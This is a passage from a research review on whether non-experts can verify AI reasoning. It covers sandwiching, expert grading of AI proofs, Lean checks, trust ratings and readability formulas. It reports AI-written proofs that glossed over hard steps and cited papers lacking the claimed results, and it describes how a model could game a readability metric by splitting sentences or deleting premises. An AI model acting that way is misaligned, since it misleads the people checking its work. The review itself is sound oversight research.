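A person and a model can score higher together than either does alone, even if the person verifies none of the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, for an expected score of 55%. The model is right on 65% of the questions, including 65% of those the person doesn't know. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest, the pair scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 79%, although the person accepts every error the model makes on the unfamiliar questions. To measure verification, researchers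 should report how often non-experts accept the model's wrong answers on questions they couldn't answer alone.

The roles of expert and non-expert are less clear when the task depends on what the non-expert wants. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to "vibe coding", in which a user describes software in ordinary language and a model builds it. The user cannot review the code, but an expert can provide the ground truth on whether it works. Only the user can say whether it is the right program, because they know better than any engineer what it is for.

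### Experts grading AI-written proofs

Sandwiching assumes that the experts' labels are right, and recent studies of AI-written proofs show how far this is true. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 proofs by six models, mostly of problems from school-level competitions. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them.

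The judges called 43% of all the proofs correct, so chance agreement would be about 51%, and kappa is about 0.80. Dekoninck and colleagues also estimate each judge's error rate, p, by assuming that the judges' mistakes are unrelated:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives a p of 5%. The assumption matters because two judges who miss the same subtle error count as agreeing. If both judges always misjudged the same 4% of the proofs, this rate of agreement would imply that each was wrong about 9% of the time.

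The judges' mistakes probably also lean toward accepting flawed proofs. When the coordinator reviewed disagreements, most involved an error that one judge had overlooked. If the judges made no false alarms and missed errors independently, the reported figures would mean that each judge missed about 8% of the flawed proofs, and that about one in eight of the proofs a judge accepted was flawed. A single expert's "correct" is therefore less reliable as ground truth than the 5% figure suggests, while "incorrect" is more reliable.

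These judges also had help from an official solution, when one existed, and, after several hundred proofs, from a model's summary of possible gaps in each proof. They said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. The 90.4% is therefore a result for experts who had this help and written rules on which omissions to allow. The judges could also decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

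Research mathematics needs more specialised judges. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems and recruited 30 referees from the relevant fields, three for each problem. Two or three referees assessed each of the 39 solutions. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, meaning its solution needed at most minor revisions.

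Referees often found that the solutions covered the routine steps in detail and passed over the hardest ones. Some solutions described a key claim as a "standard argument" without giving the argument, or cited papers that did not contain the result. A non-expert who checks each written line could approve such a solution, because the steps it does show are correct. To object, a reader has to know which step is hard and whether the standard argument exists.

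Such readers are scarce. The referees did most of their work at a two-day meeting, spending about 60 days of expert labour on 39 solutions. At that rate, checking OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 would take about 1,100 days of expert labour. Retraction Watch reported that three of the manuscripts were withdrawn the next day over a sign error. That doesn't imply an error rate of 3 in 722, because hardly anyone could have checked all the manuscripts by then.

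Checking a random sample would give a better estimate. If experts fully checked 60 randomly chosen manuscripts and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the manuscripts were flawed, provided they had missed nothing. At the same rate, this would take around 90 days of expert work.

### What a computer check leaves to people

Writing a proof in Lean greatly reduces the labour of checking it, because the computer checks that every step follows, including hard steps that a written proof might skip. But the computer does not check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. In Selden and Selden's study, the theorem was that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Lean would accept a correct proof of the converse, and a person would still have to notice the mismatch. Most of the students in the study did not notice it.

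Checking a Lean theorem's statement can be quick. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a forum post, quotes a mathematician who refused to read a 12-page AI-written argument and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later, the mathematician received a 1,076-line file written by the AI model Fable. The mathematician first scanned it to make sure it contained only theorems, because a Lean program can also delete files. The mathematician then took less than five minutes to confirm that the theorem used only concepts from mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, that it said the promised counterexample exists, and that the proof compiled.

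The standard definitions made this possible. If a proof introduces its own definitions, an expert has to read those too, and small differences can change the meaning. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 within the natural numbers gives 0, so a familiar-looking formula may not mean what the reader expects. The assumptions of a theorem can also contradict each other, in which case the theorem is true but applies to nothing. Someone also has to check that the file adds no axioms of its own. These checks require knowledge of both the subject and Lean, and the amount of work depends mainly on the length of the statement and its definitions. A longer proof doesn't add to this work, even if it runs to millions of lines.

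A study of verification can use a Lean proof as ground truth for whether a theorem is true, but not for whether an accompanying English explanation is correct. The explanation may contain a mistake that the Lean proof avoids.

### When experts disagree

Experts may disagree because one of them overlooked something or because they have different standards. The 12 mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study split 7–5, 5–7 and 6–6 on the three disputed proofs. One of these is the argument that Selden and Selden considered valid, which five of the mathematicians rejected. The mathematicians would score 79% by Selden and Selden's labels on the four shared arguments, slightly less than the eight students scored at the end of their interviews, but few people would conclude that the students were better judges.

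Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues tested the two explanations in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013). They asked 109 mathematicians to judge one proof in undergraduate calculus and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians accepted the proof more often than pure mathematicians did. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. If they had merely overlooked the problem, more of them should have changed their minds.

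The disagreement may be limited to certain kinds of argument. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019), 94 mathematicians evaluated five arguments and largely agreed about the typical proofs, but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. Experts can also judge identical arguments differently depending on who they think wrote them, as nine mathematicians did in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*. An expert might fill in a gap for a respected colleague but not for a student or a model. Researchers should therefore hide the source of a trace from the people who label it.

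Researchers can also show each expert the other's objection and let both revise their verdicts. If the experts then agree, the researchers can correct the label. If the experts still disagree, the item has no single correct label, and the researchers can report raters' scores under each standard.

Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between raters. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect rater scores 95%, and a rater who is right 80% of the time scores 77%. The measured gap is 18 points, while the true gap is 20.

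For some problems, no one is yet qualified to supply a label. Abouzaid and colleagues chose problems that their contributors had already solved, but a known solution doesn't settle whether a different argument works. On one problem, an AI system found a correct proof that took a different approach from the human one, and the referees had to judge the new argument itself. Mathematicians normally wait before accepting new results. Greiffenhagen, who studied how mathematicians check papers, says publication is often only the first step towards acceptance. The rest may take years, and people who need to act on a model's reasoning have to decide before then. Researchers who run sandwiching experiments avoid the wait by using problems that experts can already settle, but they have to assume that a technique that works on those problems will also work where no expert can check the result.

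## Do ratings of clarity, trust and preference predict verification?

Researchers can ask readers how clear or trustworthy a trace seems even when nobody can supply a ground-truth label. These ratings also matter because people may avoid a display they dislike and developers train models on human approval.

But a rating can only reflect what the reader noticed. Someone who misses the 16 cm hypotenuse in the triangle example has no reason to trust that trace less than a correct one. A low rating for ease is also ambiguous, because a trace can feel hard to read either when the writing is bad or when the reader is checking it carefully.

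### The explanation people preferred

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found such a gap with an earlier kind of AI explanation. Participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer, which was right 75% of the time, and explained it either by listing the main ingredients it had recognised or by showing four meals it treated as similar. In the main condition, 65 people used both kinds of explanation, for 12 meals each.

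| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Participants who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Right decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People preferred and trusted the ingredient list, but with it they accepted more of the wrong recommendations. The list seems to have made people slightly worse at telling wrong recommendations from right ones and more reluctant to reject recommendations. Calculated from these averages, d', which measures the first effect, was 0.83 with the list and 1.10 with the similar meals, and c, which measures the second, was 0.46 and 0.22. Overall accuracy hardly differed, because only a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly the same setup and got the same main results.

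The preference depended on the task. Another 183 people had to predict what the AI would decide, which forced them to study the explanations, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. So did 8 of 11 people who made the original decisions while thinking aloud. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people who were free to ignore the explanations relied on the AI instead of making the effort to examine the lists, but they did not measure attention directly. Even so, people asked to study and rate a trace may express a different preference from the one they would have when they just need an answer.

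### Six layouts for the same reasoning

Lim and colleagues made a similar comparison with reasoning traces, using 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved each problem in six formats: a direct answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, self-consistency (which samples several solutions and takes the majority answer), Plan-and-Solve (which states a plan and then carries it out), Least-to-Most (which splits the problem into smaller questions), and Buffer of Thoughts (which applies a general template).

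Each participant saw three problems in all six formats. They answered questions about the structure of the first, looked for planted errors in the second, and rated their trust in the third. At the end, they answered several questions about which format was best and could choose "no difference".

| Format | Votes: most helpful overall | Votes: easiest to detect errors | Votes: easiest to see where it went wrong | False alarms | Errors located |
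|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 11 | 16 | 10 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 | 6 | 5 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
| Least-to-Most | 11 | 9 | 13 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |
| Direct answer | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Self-consistency | 0 | 2 | 2 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |

Plan-and-Solve received the most votes overall, with 26% compared with 22% for plain reasoning. But people wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct Plan-and-Solve traces, compared with 7.7% of the correct plain ones. They also located only 57.1% of the errors in Plan-and-Solve traces, compared with 95.5% in plain ones. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences do not match how well they verify.

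The counts support only part of this. If one person had switched their vote from Plan-and-Solve to plain reasoning, the two would have tied. The false-alarm rates differ by three verdicts, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.42. Some of these "false alarms" may have been confusion, because the count includes answers of "I cannot determine".

The evidence for a difference in localisation is stronger (p = 0.004). The localisation percentages leave out people who missed the error or could not name a step. Across all 24 flawed traces that people saw in each format, they located 21 errors with plain reasoning and 12 with Plan-and-Solve (p = 0.01). But six formats make 15 pairs, and correcting for all of them raises the p-value of 0.004 to about 0.06.

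In each of these two formats, the verdicts on flawed traces also covered only six traces, so one or two ambiguous errors could account for much of the gap. People noticed 23 of the 24 errors in Plan-and-Solve but often pointed to a different step from the one the researchers had altered. The same happened with Buffer of Thoughts. Both formats describe an approach before applying it, so a mistake may appear in two places, and a reader could reasonably choose either.

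Detection rates were between 92% and 96% in every format, too high to show whether the formats differ. Participants saw the same problem six times, with errors in only some of the versions, so they could notice a flawed version by comparing it with a correct one. In ordinary use, people usually can't make this comparison because they see only one trace.

The votes on specific questions predicted verification better than the overall vote. Plain reasoning and Least-to-Most came first and second in the votes on both questions about errors, and they had the best localisation. Lim and colleagues stress that Least-to-Most had the highest false-alarm rate, but with one fewer false alarm it would have ranked third.

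Rank correlations, which are 1 when two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated, show the same pattern. Localisation has a correlation of 0.06 with the overall vote, 0.49 with the vote on detecting errors and 0.37 with the vote on finding where the reasoning went wrong. With six formats, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the advantage of specific questions is plausible but unproven.

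The overall question was fairly specific, since it asked which format was most helpful "for evaluating AI-generated outputs". Participants also voted after searching for errors, so they could draw on that experience. Votes from people who had only read the traces might predict verification less well.

Plain reasoning also got the highest average ratings for ease of understanding (4.12 out of 5) and willingness to rely on it (4.04). But Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the problems for the error task, so people weren't wrong to trust the traces they rated. To measure whether trust is calibrated, they would have needed ratings of flawed traces too.

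### When a reader finds a trace helpful

A rating that identifies the best format might still fail to identify which traces a reader has judged correctly. Testing this requires a rating and a verdict on the same trace, which Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, collected. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. In one condition, 25 people saw the full reasoning trace of the model DeepSeek R1. After each verdict, they said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The reported percentages imply these counts:

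| | Reader found the trace helpful | Reader found it unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 55 of 62 (89%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 43 of 51 (84%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 66.7% |
| d' | 0.20 | 0.82 |

When people rated a trace helpful, they accepted almost every answer and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference in acceptance is far too large to be chance, but the 11-point difference in accuracy could be (p ≈ 0.11, even assuming every verdict is independent). It is also unclear which caused which. People rated the trace after giving their verdict, so accepting an answer may have made them more inclined to call its reasoning helpful.

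Other kinds of explanation gave different results. When people saw arguments both for and against the answer, their accuracy was 64.0% if they found the explanation helpful and 50.9% if they did not. For summaries of the trace, the two figures were nearly equal. These differences vary in direction and none is statistically significant on its own, so researchers cannot estimate accuracy from a "helpful" rating.

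Ratings also didn't match how accurately people judged answers with each kind of explanation. A different model had written one-sided arguments for an answer afterwards. Readers found 83% of these arguments helpful, but only 56.5% of the traces. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 58.3% with the arguments and 60.4% with the traces.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, traces and two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by about the same amount. Accuracy was 60.4% with either, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. Calculated from the acceptance rates, d' was 0.57 with traces, 0.54 with two-sided explanations and 0.16 with the answer alone. These figures do not support the paper's description of traces as persuasive but not informative, or its claim that only two-sided explanations improved this ability. Traces and two-sided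 explanations differed in bias, as people accepted 64.5% of the answers with traces and 57.3% with two-sided explanations, the same share as with the answer alone. That is a reason to prefer two-sided explanations where false acceptances are harmful.

### Trust after a missed error

Park and colleagues also asked people to rate the reasoning they had checked for errors. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 1.99 among people who reported a planted error and 3.12 among those who missed it. People who read reasoning without a planted error averaged 3.23, almost the same as those who missed one.

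Trust correlated at −0.45 with reporting an error and +0.82 with agreeing with the model's verdict. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people trust conclusions they like regardless of the reasoning. But the negative correlation could also reflect good judgement, since people should trust a system less after finding a mistake. A high rating can come from someone who checked sound reasoning or from someone who overlooked a flaw. People missed the error and still reported high trust or agreement in 27.5% of trials with an omission, about twice the rate for contradictions and hallucinations.

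Average trust was lowest for the kinds of error people caught most often. It was 2.86 for omissions, 2.33 for contradictions and 2.22 for hallucinations. Researchers who know which traces are flawed can therefore use the drop in trust between sound and flawed traces as a rough measure of detection. But they could simply ask people whether each trace is flawed.

### A sentence about confidence

The wording of a trace can change how much people trust it, even when the reasoning stays the same. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions, each with a model's answer and a written rationale. Half of the rationales contained a factual or logical flaw. The rationales ended with a sentence expressing confidence in the reasoning, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

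| | Trust in the information (1–5) | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 4.09 | 94% |
| Flawed rationale | 3.81 | 86% |
| Confident sentence | 4.14 | 96% |
| No such sentence | 3.97 | 91% |
| Doubtful sentence | 3.75 | 84% |

People trusted flawed rationales less, but changing the last sentence from doubtful to confident shifted trust by 0.39 points, compared with 0.28 for removing the flaw. The researchers added doubtful and confident endings to correct and flawed rationales alike, so readers could not use them to tell which rationales were flawed.

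The acceptance rates do not measure whether people noticed the flaws. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Both rationales correctly concluded that it is not, but the flawed one first placed Miami in California. Someone could spot that mistake and still accept the answer, as with the triangle. The researchers also asked whether each rationale seemed correct and consistent with the answer, but they report results only for trust, confidence and acceptance.

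Park and colleagues found that confident wording barely changed trust, but they changed words within the reasoning and showed each person one item. People in the rationale study saw all three endings and could compare them. An explicit statement of confidence may affect ratings more than scattered words like "definitely".

### Easy to follow, but complete?

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared how well traces worked as training material with how people rated them. The researchers trained four small models on questions about which events overlapped in time, using DeepSeek R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or correct traces generated by a program. The R1 traces produced the most accurate model in three of four cases. But 100 people also rated the traces, with 25 rating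 each kind, and the R1 traces received the lowest ratings for interpretability and the highest for mental demand.

This result concerns what helps a model learn. Participants saw five questions with answers and traces, then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I understood the reasoning followed by the model". They were not asked to find an error or decide whether an answer was correct, so the study did not test verification. The R1 traces might have been harder to check as well as harder to read, but the ratings cannot establish that.

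Impressions of completeness can mislead. Participants rated their agreement that the reasoning had no major gaps or missing steps at 3.33 out of 5 for the full R1 traces and 4.54 for the summaries. (The paper calls these figures medians, but they are presumably means, since the ratings were whole numbers.) The researchers had asked a model to compress each trace to under 100 words, so the summaries probably left out steps that the full traces contained, though they may have left out only digressions. A reader who sees only a summary cannot tell what is missing, and people in Park and colleagues' study caught missing steps less often than any other type of error.

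### Knowing which steps mattered to the model

A reader may also feel that a clear trace reveals how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 80 people and 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed part of a trace, marked a target sentence, and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. They determined the right answer by deleting one earlier sentence at a time and having the model rewrite the target sentence with no randomness. If the meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

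Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right 40% of the time. Participants did better on traces from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on those from Qwen3 (20.9%).

One example shows why the task is so hard. The problem says that James runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The target depended on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started to plan what to find first. Most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but deleting that one did not change the target, presumably because the problem still contained the number.

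This test measures whether people understand the process that generated the text, and the models had solved all the problems correctly. Low scores therefore do not mean that people cannot verify the reasoning. A reader could correctly check every line of the sprint calculation and still choose the wrong sentence.

Lim and colleagues' data also suggest that people can find a false step in a trace without agreeing on which of the true steps matter most. Lim and colleagues asked people which step led most directly to the answer and which one introduced an important supporting fact. For plain step-by-step reasoning, agreement was 0.30 on the first question and 0.07 on the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People located 21 of 22 errors in this same format.

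Levy and colleagues also asked participants how well they expected to do. Their expectations had almost no relation to their scores (rank correlation −0.09), perhaps partly because the scores were so noisy. With 50 questions and 29% accuracy, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation was 8.6. More than half of the variance was therefore probably luck, which would have made any real link between confidence and ability look weaker. A fairer test would ask participants to predict their own accuracy at finding errors, using a set of traces on which some participants do much better than others.

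## Do readability formulas predict whether reasoning can be checked?

Ratings of clarity have to come from readers. A readability formula needs only the text, so a computer can score thousands of traces in seconds. One of the best known is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, so a text with a grade of 8 should suit a typical eighth-grader, aged 13 or 14. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) surveyed 18 papers on plain-language summaries and found that this was the most common readability measure.

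### Filling in blanks in Navy manuals

Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, fitted the formula for the US Navy, whose training manuals were too hard for many of the people who used them. They gave 531 enlisted personnel nine passages each, from a set of 18 taken from the manuals, and asked them to fill in every fifth word, which had been removed. Only the exact word counted as correct. Participants also took a standard reading test that placed them at a school grade. The researchers set a passage's difficulty at the grade where half of the readers filled in at least 35% of the blanks correctly. They then chose the weights for sentence length and syllables that best predicted these 18 difficulties.

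This procedure measures how well people can follow a text and guess its wording, not whether they notice that the text is wrong. It could penalise them for noticing. If the triangle trace with the 16 cm hypotenuse had been one of the passages, a reader who worked out the right length and wrote 13 in the blank would have lost a mark.

The formula also fit loosely, with an average error of 2.1 grades. It came within one grade of the measured difficulty for only 5 of the 18 passages in Kincaid and colleagues' own data, although they describe readability formulas as accurate to within one grade. It put a passage on when to salute at grade 9.3, but the measured difficulty was 5.8, perhaps because the recruits already knew the rules. It put a passage on rope at 11.8, but the measured difficulty was 16.1. The researchers had fitted the formula to these same passages, so it would probably do worse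 on new ones.

### A wrong digit and two full stops

Here is a short solution to the triangle problem: "The legs are 5 and 12. The hypotenuse is 13. The perimeter is 30." It has 3 sentences, 14 words and, read aloud, 22 syllables, so its grade is 4.8. Changing the hypotenuse to 16 makes the second sentence false but leaves the counts and the grade the same. Changing it to 17 would raise the grade to 5.6, but only because "seventeen" has one more syllable than "thirteen".

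Punctuation has a much larger effect. The sentence "The shop sold 12 red pens on Monday, and it sold 15 blue pens on Tuesday, so it sold 27 pens over two days." has 24 words. Replacing its two commas with full stops gives three sentences of eight words each, with the same words and claims. The sentence-length term falls from 0.39 × 24 = 9.36 to 0.39 × 8 = 3.12, which lowers the grade from 9.0 to 2.8.

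A readability formula could still be a proxy for how easily people find errors, even though it doesn't measure errors itself. Print size might predict this too. The formula would be useful if raters caught more errors in traces with lower reading grades. Developers could also use it to improve traces if lowering a trace's grade made raters catch more errors.

### Lowering the grade by six years

Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, tested whether lowering a text's readability grade helps people understand it. (Other papers cite these experiments as Duffy and Kabance.) They rewrote eight passages from a reading test, which had an average grade of 11.5. Using more common words lowered the average to 10.1, using short, simple sentences lowered it to 7.3, and doing both lowered it to 5.5. The readers were 1,169 young men in Navy recruit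 training.

| Recruits | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | Saw the questions, then read at a slow pace | Simpler words raised scores from 60.0% to 63.3% |
| 571 | Had the questions and passages together, under time pressure | Simpler words raised weaker readers' scores from 26.0% to 30.7% |
| 124 | Filled in every fifth word, with no time limit | Making both changes raised scores by 1.5 points, which was not significant |
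| 244 | Read each passage, then answered from memory | Simpler words raised weaker readers' scores by about 13 points and barely affected better readers |

Duffy and U'Ren considered only the 13-point gain large enough to matter in practice. The formula also ranked the changes in the wrong order. Shorter sentences lowered the grade level by 4.2 but did not significantly improve comprehension in any experiment, while simpler words lowered it by only 1.4 and produced nearly all of the gains. The version with both changes had the lowest grade level, but when weaker readers answered from memory, it helped them less than simpler words alone.

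The exception for weaker readers could matter for long traces, where a rater at step 40 may need to remember what step 3 established. But the researchers had simplified the words in the questions too, so some of the 13 points may have come from easier questions. Readers also only had to report what the passages said, not judge whether it was true.

Rewriting a text can also change its claims. In one passage about Spanish soldiers leaving a city at night, the van (front) of the army comes out onto a causeway. The version with simpler words replaces "van" with "look-out" and "causeway" with "highway". These changes do little harm in a story, but a similar substitution in a proof could introduce an error or remove one that a rater was supposed to find.

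### Why the correlation did not survive rewriting

The formula did predict comprehension when Duffy and U'Ren compared different passages. In the first experiment, recruits did better on original passages with lower grade levels, with a correlation of −0.70 across the eight passages. The correlation was −0.77 for the eight fully simplified passages, and −0.84 when recruits answered from memory. Eight passages is a very small sample, though, and an earlier analysis they cite found a correlation of only 0.10 among university students. Even a strong correlation across existing texts would not show that rewriting a text improves comprehension.

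Duffy and U'Ren suggest that a conscientious writer uses simple words and sentences but also organises the material well and gives examples. If so, short sentences are a sign of good writing but not the main reason people understand it. Splitting a careless writer's sentences lowers the readability grade but doesn't add the missing examples.

Kincaid and colleagues found that sentence length helps predict difficulty. When they added it to a related formula that used only the share of one-syllable words, the variation in difficulty that the formula explained rose from 42% to 58%. They also recognised the risk that if a formula includes sentence length, it is easy to "simply cut sentences in two".

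The same thing could happen with reasoning traces. Suppose a model writes short sentences when it solves easy problems and long ones when it solves hard problems. Raters will probably catch more errors on the easy problems, so the readability grade will predict verification accuracy overall. If a developer then had the model split its long sentences, the traces for hard problems might get the same low grades as the others, but the mathematics would be just as hard to check.

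### Nonsense with a good grade

Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, showed that crude edits can sharply lower a text's Flesch-Kincaid grade. They took the output of five text simplification systems, which rewrite sentences in plainer language, and damaged it in six ways. The most effective was to insert a full stop at a random point in a sentence and replace its longest word with "the". Doing this to every sentence from one system, Dress-Ls, lowered the grade of its output from 5.02 to 0.16.

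The same treatment could turn the triangle solution into "The the are. 5 and 12. The the is. 13. The the is. 30." Its grade would fall from 4.8 to −1.2, below the first year of school.

Much smaller edits can change which system ranks best. Dress-Ls originally had a grade of 5.02, worse than the 4.78 of a system called Hybrid. Adding random full stops to 10% of its sentences improved its grade to 4.54 and moved it into first place. BLEU and SARI, two other standard metrics, compare a system's output with simplifications written by people, and they hardly reflected the damage. BLEU fell from 0.237 to 0.233 and SARI stayed at about 0.363, so reporting them alongside the grade would not have exposed the manipulation.

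A system can also get a low grade without anyone trying to game it. Hybrid's sentences averaged 12.4 words, compared with 23.1 in the source text, although it never split a sentence. Tanprasert and Kauchak infer that it deleted material instead. If a model shortened its reasoning this way, its grade would fall, but it might delete a premise. Park and colleagues found that readers often overlook missing premises, so the reasoning would be harder to check.

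*Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) describes a simplification model whose training objective included the Flesch–Kincaid grade, limited to a range of 4 to 20. The model gets no reward for going below grade 4, but within that range it can still increase its reward by splitting sentences or deleting words.

### How well formulas match readers' ratings

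Recent studies have compared readability formulas with people's judgments. Cachola and colleagues used 60 summaries of 10 scientific papers. People had rated each summary for reading ease from 1 to 5. The researchers scored each summary with eight formulas and asked five language models to rate it.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Best language model (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.56 |
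| Weakest language model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.45 |
| Dale–Chall | 0.37 |
| Coleman–Liau | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 0.16 |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 |

Six of the eight formulas had correlations below 0.3. With 60 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for Flesch–Kincaid is about −0.10 to 0.40, and it should be wider because the summaries cover only 10 papers. The exact ranking of the formulas is therefore uncertain. The models also had a small advantage because Cachola and colleagues tried three prompts and reported the one that worked best on these same summaries.

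Flesch Reading Ease uses the same two inputs as Flesch–Kincaid but gives sentence length less weight relative to syllables per word. Its higher correlation may be due to chance, but it is consistent with the Navy finding that sentence length had little effect on comprehension.

Readability formulas can rate technical writing as easy to read. Cachola and colleagues applied Flesch–Kincaid to ten collections of scientific summaries, and it ranked abstracts written for computer scientists as the second most readable, but the best language model ranked them last. One medical abstract about glycochenodeoxycholic acid got a grade of 10.0 (lower is easier), while a children's article about wind power got 16.5. The medical abstract repeatedly shortens the acid's name to "GCDC", and Cachola and colleagues noticed that acronyms improve a text's score. Mathematical reasoning could also score as easier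 than it is, since variables such as x and n are one-syllable words, however hard it is to remember what they stand for.

*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) ranked formulas, simple counts and six model-based scores on five datasets by how closely each matched the readability labels. The best model-based scores had an average rank of 2.4, compared with 8.6 for the best traditional measure, a count of difficult words. But a model trained to rate readability came last, with an average rank of 21.0. Belem and colleagues suggest that it gave nearly every text the same rating because nearly all were clear and grammatical.

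The formulas did well on some of this material. For 117 human-written explanations, both Flesch formulas had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the labels, not far below the best model's 0.73. So a low correlation in one study doesn't show that formulas fail everywhere. The two studies overlap because both used scientific summaries from the same earlier project.

Results were weaker for simplified text. Cardon and Doğruöz compared eight formulas and 1,066 other text features with people's ratings of simplified sentences. None had a correlation above about 0.22 with ratings of simplicity.

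All of these studies compare formulas with labels that record what readers thought of a text, the school grade it was meant for, or the level its writer was aiming at, depending on the dataset. None of them asked readers to find an error. Perceived clarity is an unreliable proxy for verification, so a formula that predicts perceived clarity is an even more indirect measure. Cachola and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between Flesch–Kincaid and readers' ratings. If those ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with verification accuracy, and Flesch–Kincaid predicted accuracy only through them, the formula's correlation with accuracy would be 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08.

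The models' advantage can also disappear when readability is measured by how easily people read a text instead of how they rate it. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) measured adults' reading ease from their eye movements. Traditional formulas, commercial systems and leading language models all predicted it poorly compared with the word properties that psycholinguists normally use to predict reading times. The models' better match with ratings may therefore mean that they predict people's opinions of a text but not how easily people read it.

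### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested a readability formula against verification accuracy on reasoning traces. Lim and colleagues come closest. They measured false alarms and localisation for six layouts but did not report a readability score for the traces. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores traces automatically, but it uses their length, repetition and changes of direction, and how well a weaker model continues them.

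A first test would need no new verdicts, because researchers could calculate readability grades for traces that people have already judged. They would have to compare traces of similar difficulty, because traces for easy problems might both have lower grades and be easier to check. To test whether lowering the grade helps, they would need to rewrite each trace at two grades, keep the steps and errors the same, and randomly assign raters to one version. The Navy experiments suggest that any effect could be small. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 verdicts on each version, even if every verdict were independent.

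### What formulas can still do

Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend reporting average sentence length and syllables per word separately, as a description of what a system does. These figures could show a developer that a model's sentences have doubled in length since the last round of training, but somebody would have to read the traces to find out whether this matters. Researchers comparing two kinds of trace can also use the figures to check that both have similar sentence and word lengths, so that a difference in raters' accuracy is less likely to come from style.

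Even for these purposes, researchers need to use the same software throughout. *CANVAS* (2026), a study of AI systems that describe works of art, uses Flesch Reading Ease only to compare models, because the score is too coarse to grade texts of two or three sentences. When the researchers recalculated the scores for 150 texts, 18 changed because of how the program handled apostrophes, one of them by 6.72 points. Numerals cause a similar problem in mathematics. If a program counts each one as a single syllable, the grade of the triangle solution falls from 4.8 to 3.1.

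A very high grade can also be a reason to look at a trace before giving it to non-experts. Duffy and U'Ren accept that simplification can help when many of the words are unfamiliar to readers, the sentences are extremely complex, and the task requires more than looking up a fact. But the developer should have a person or a model explain the unfamiliar terms, even if the explanations raise the grade.

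## Can another model stand in for the human rater?

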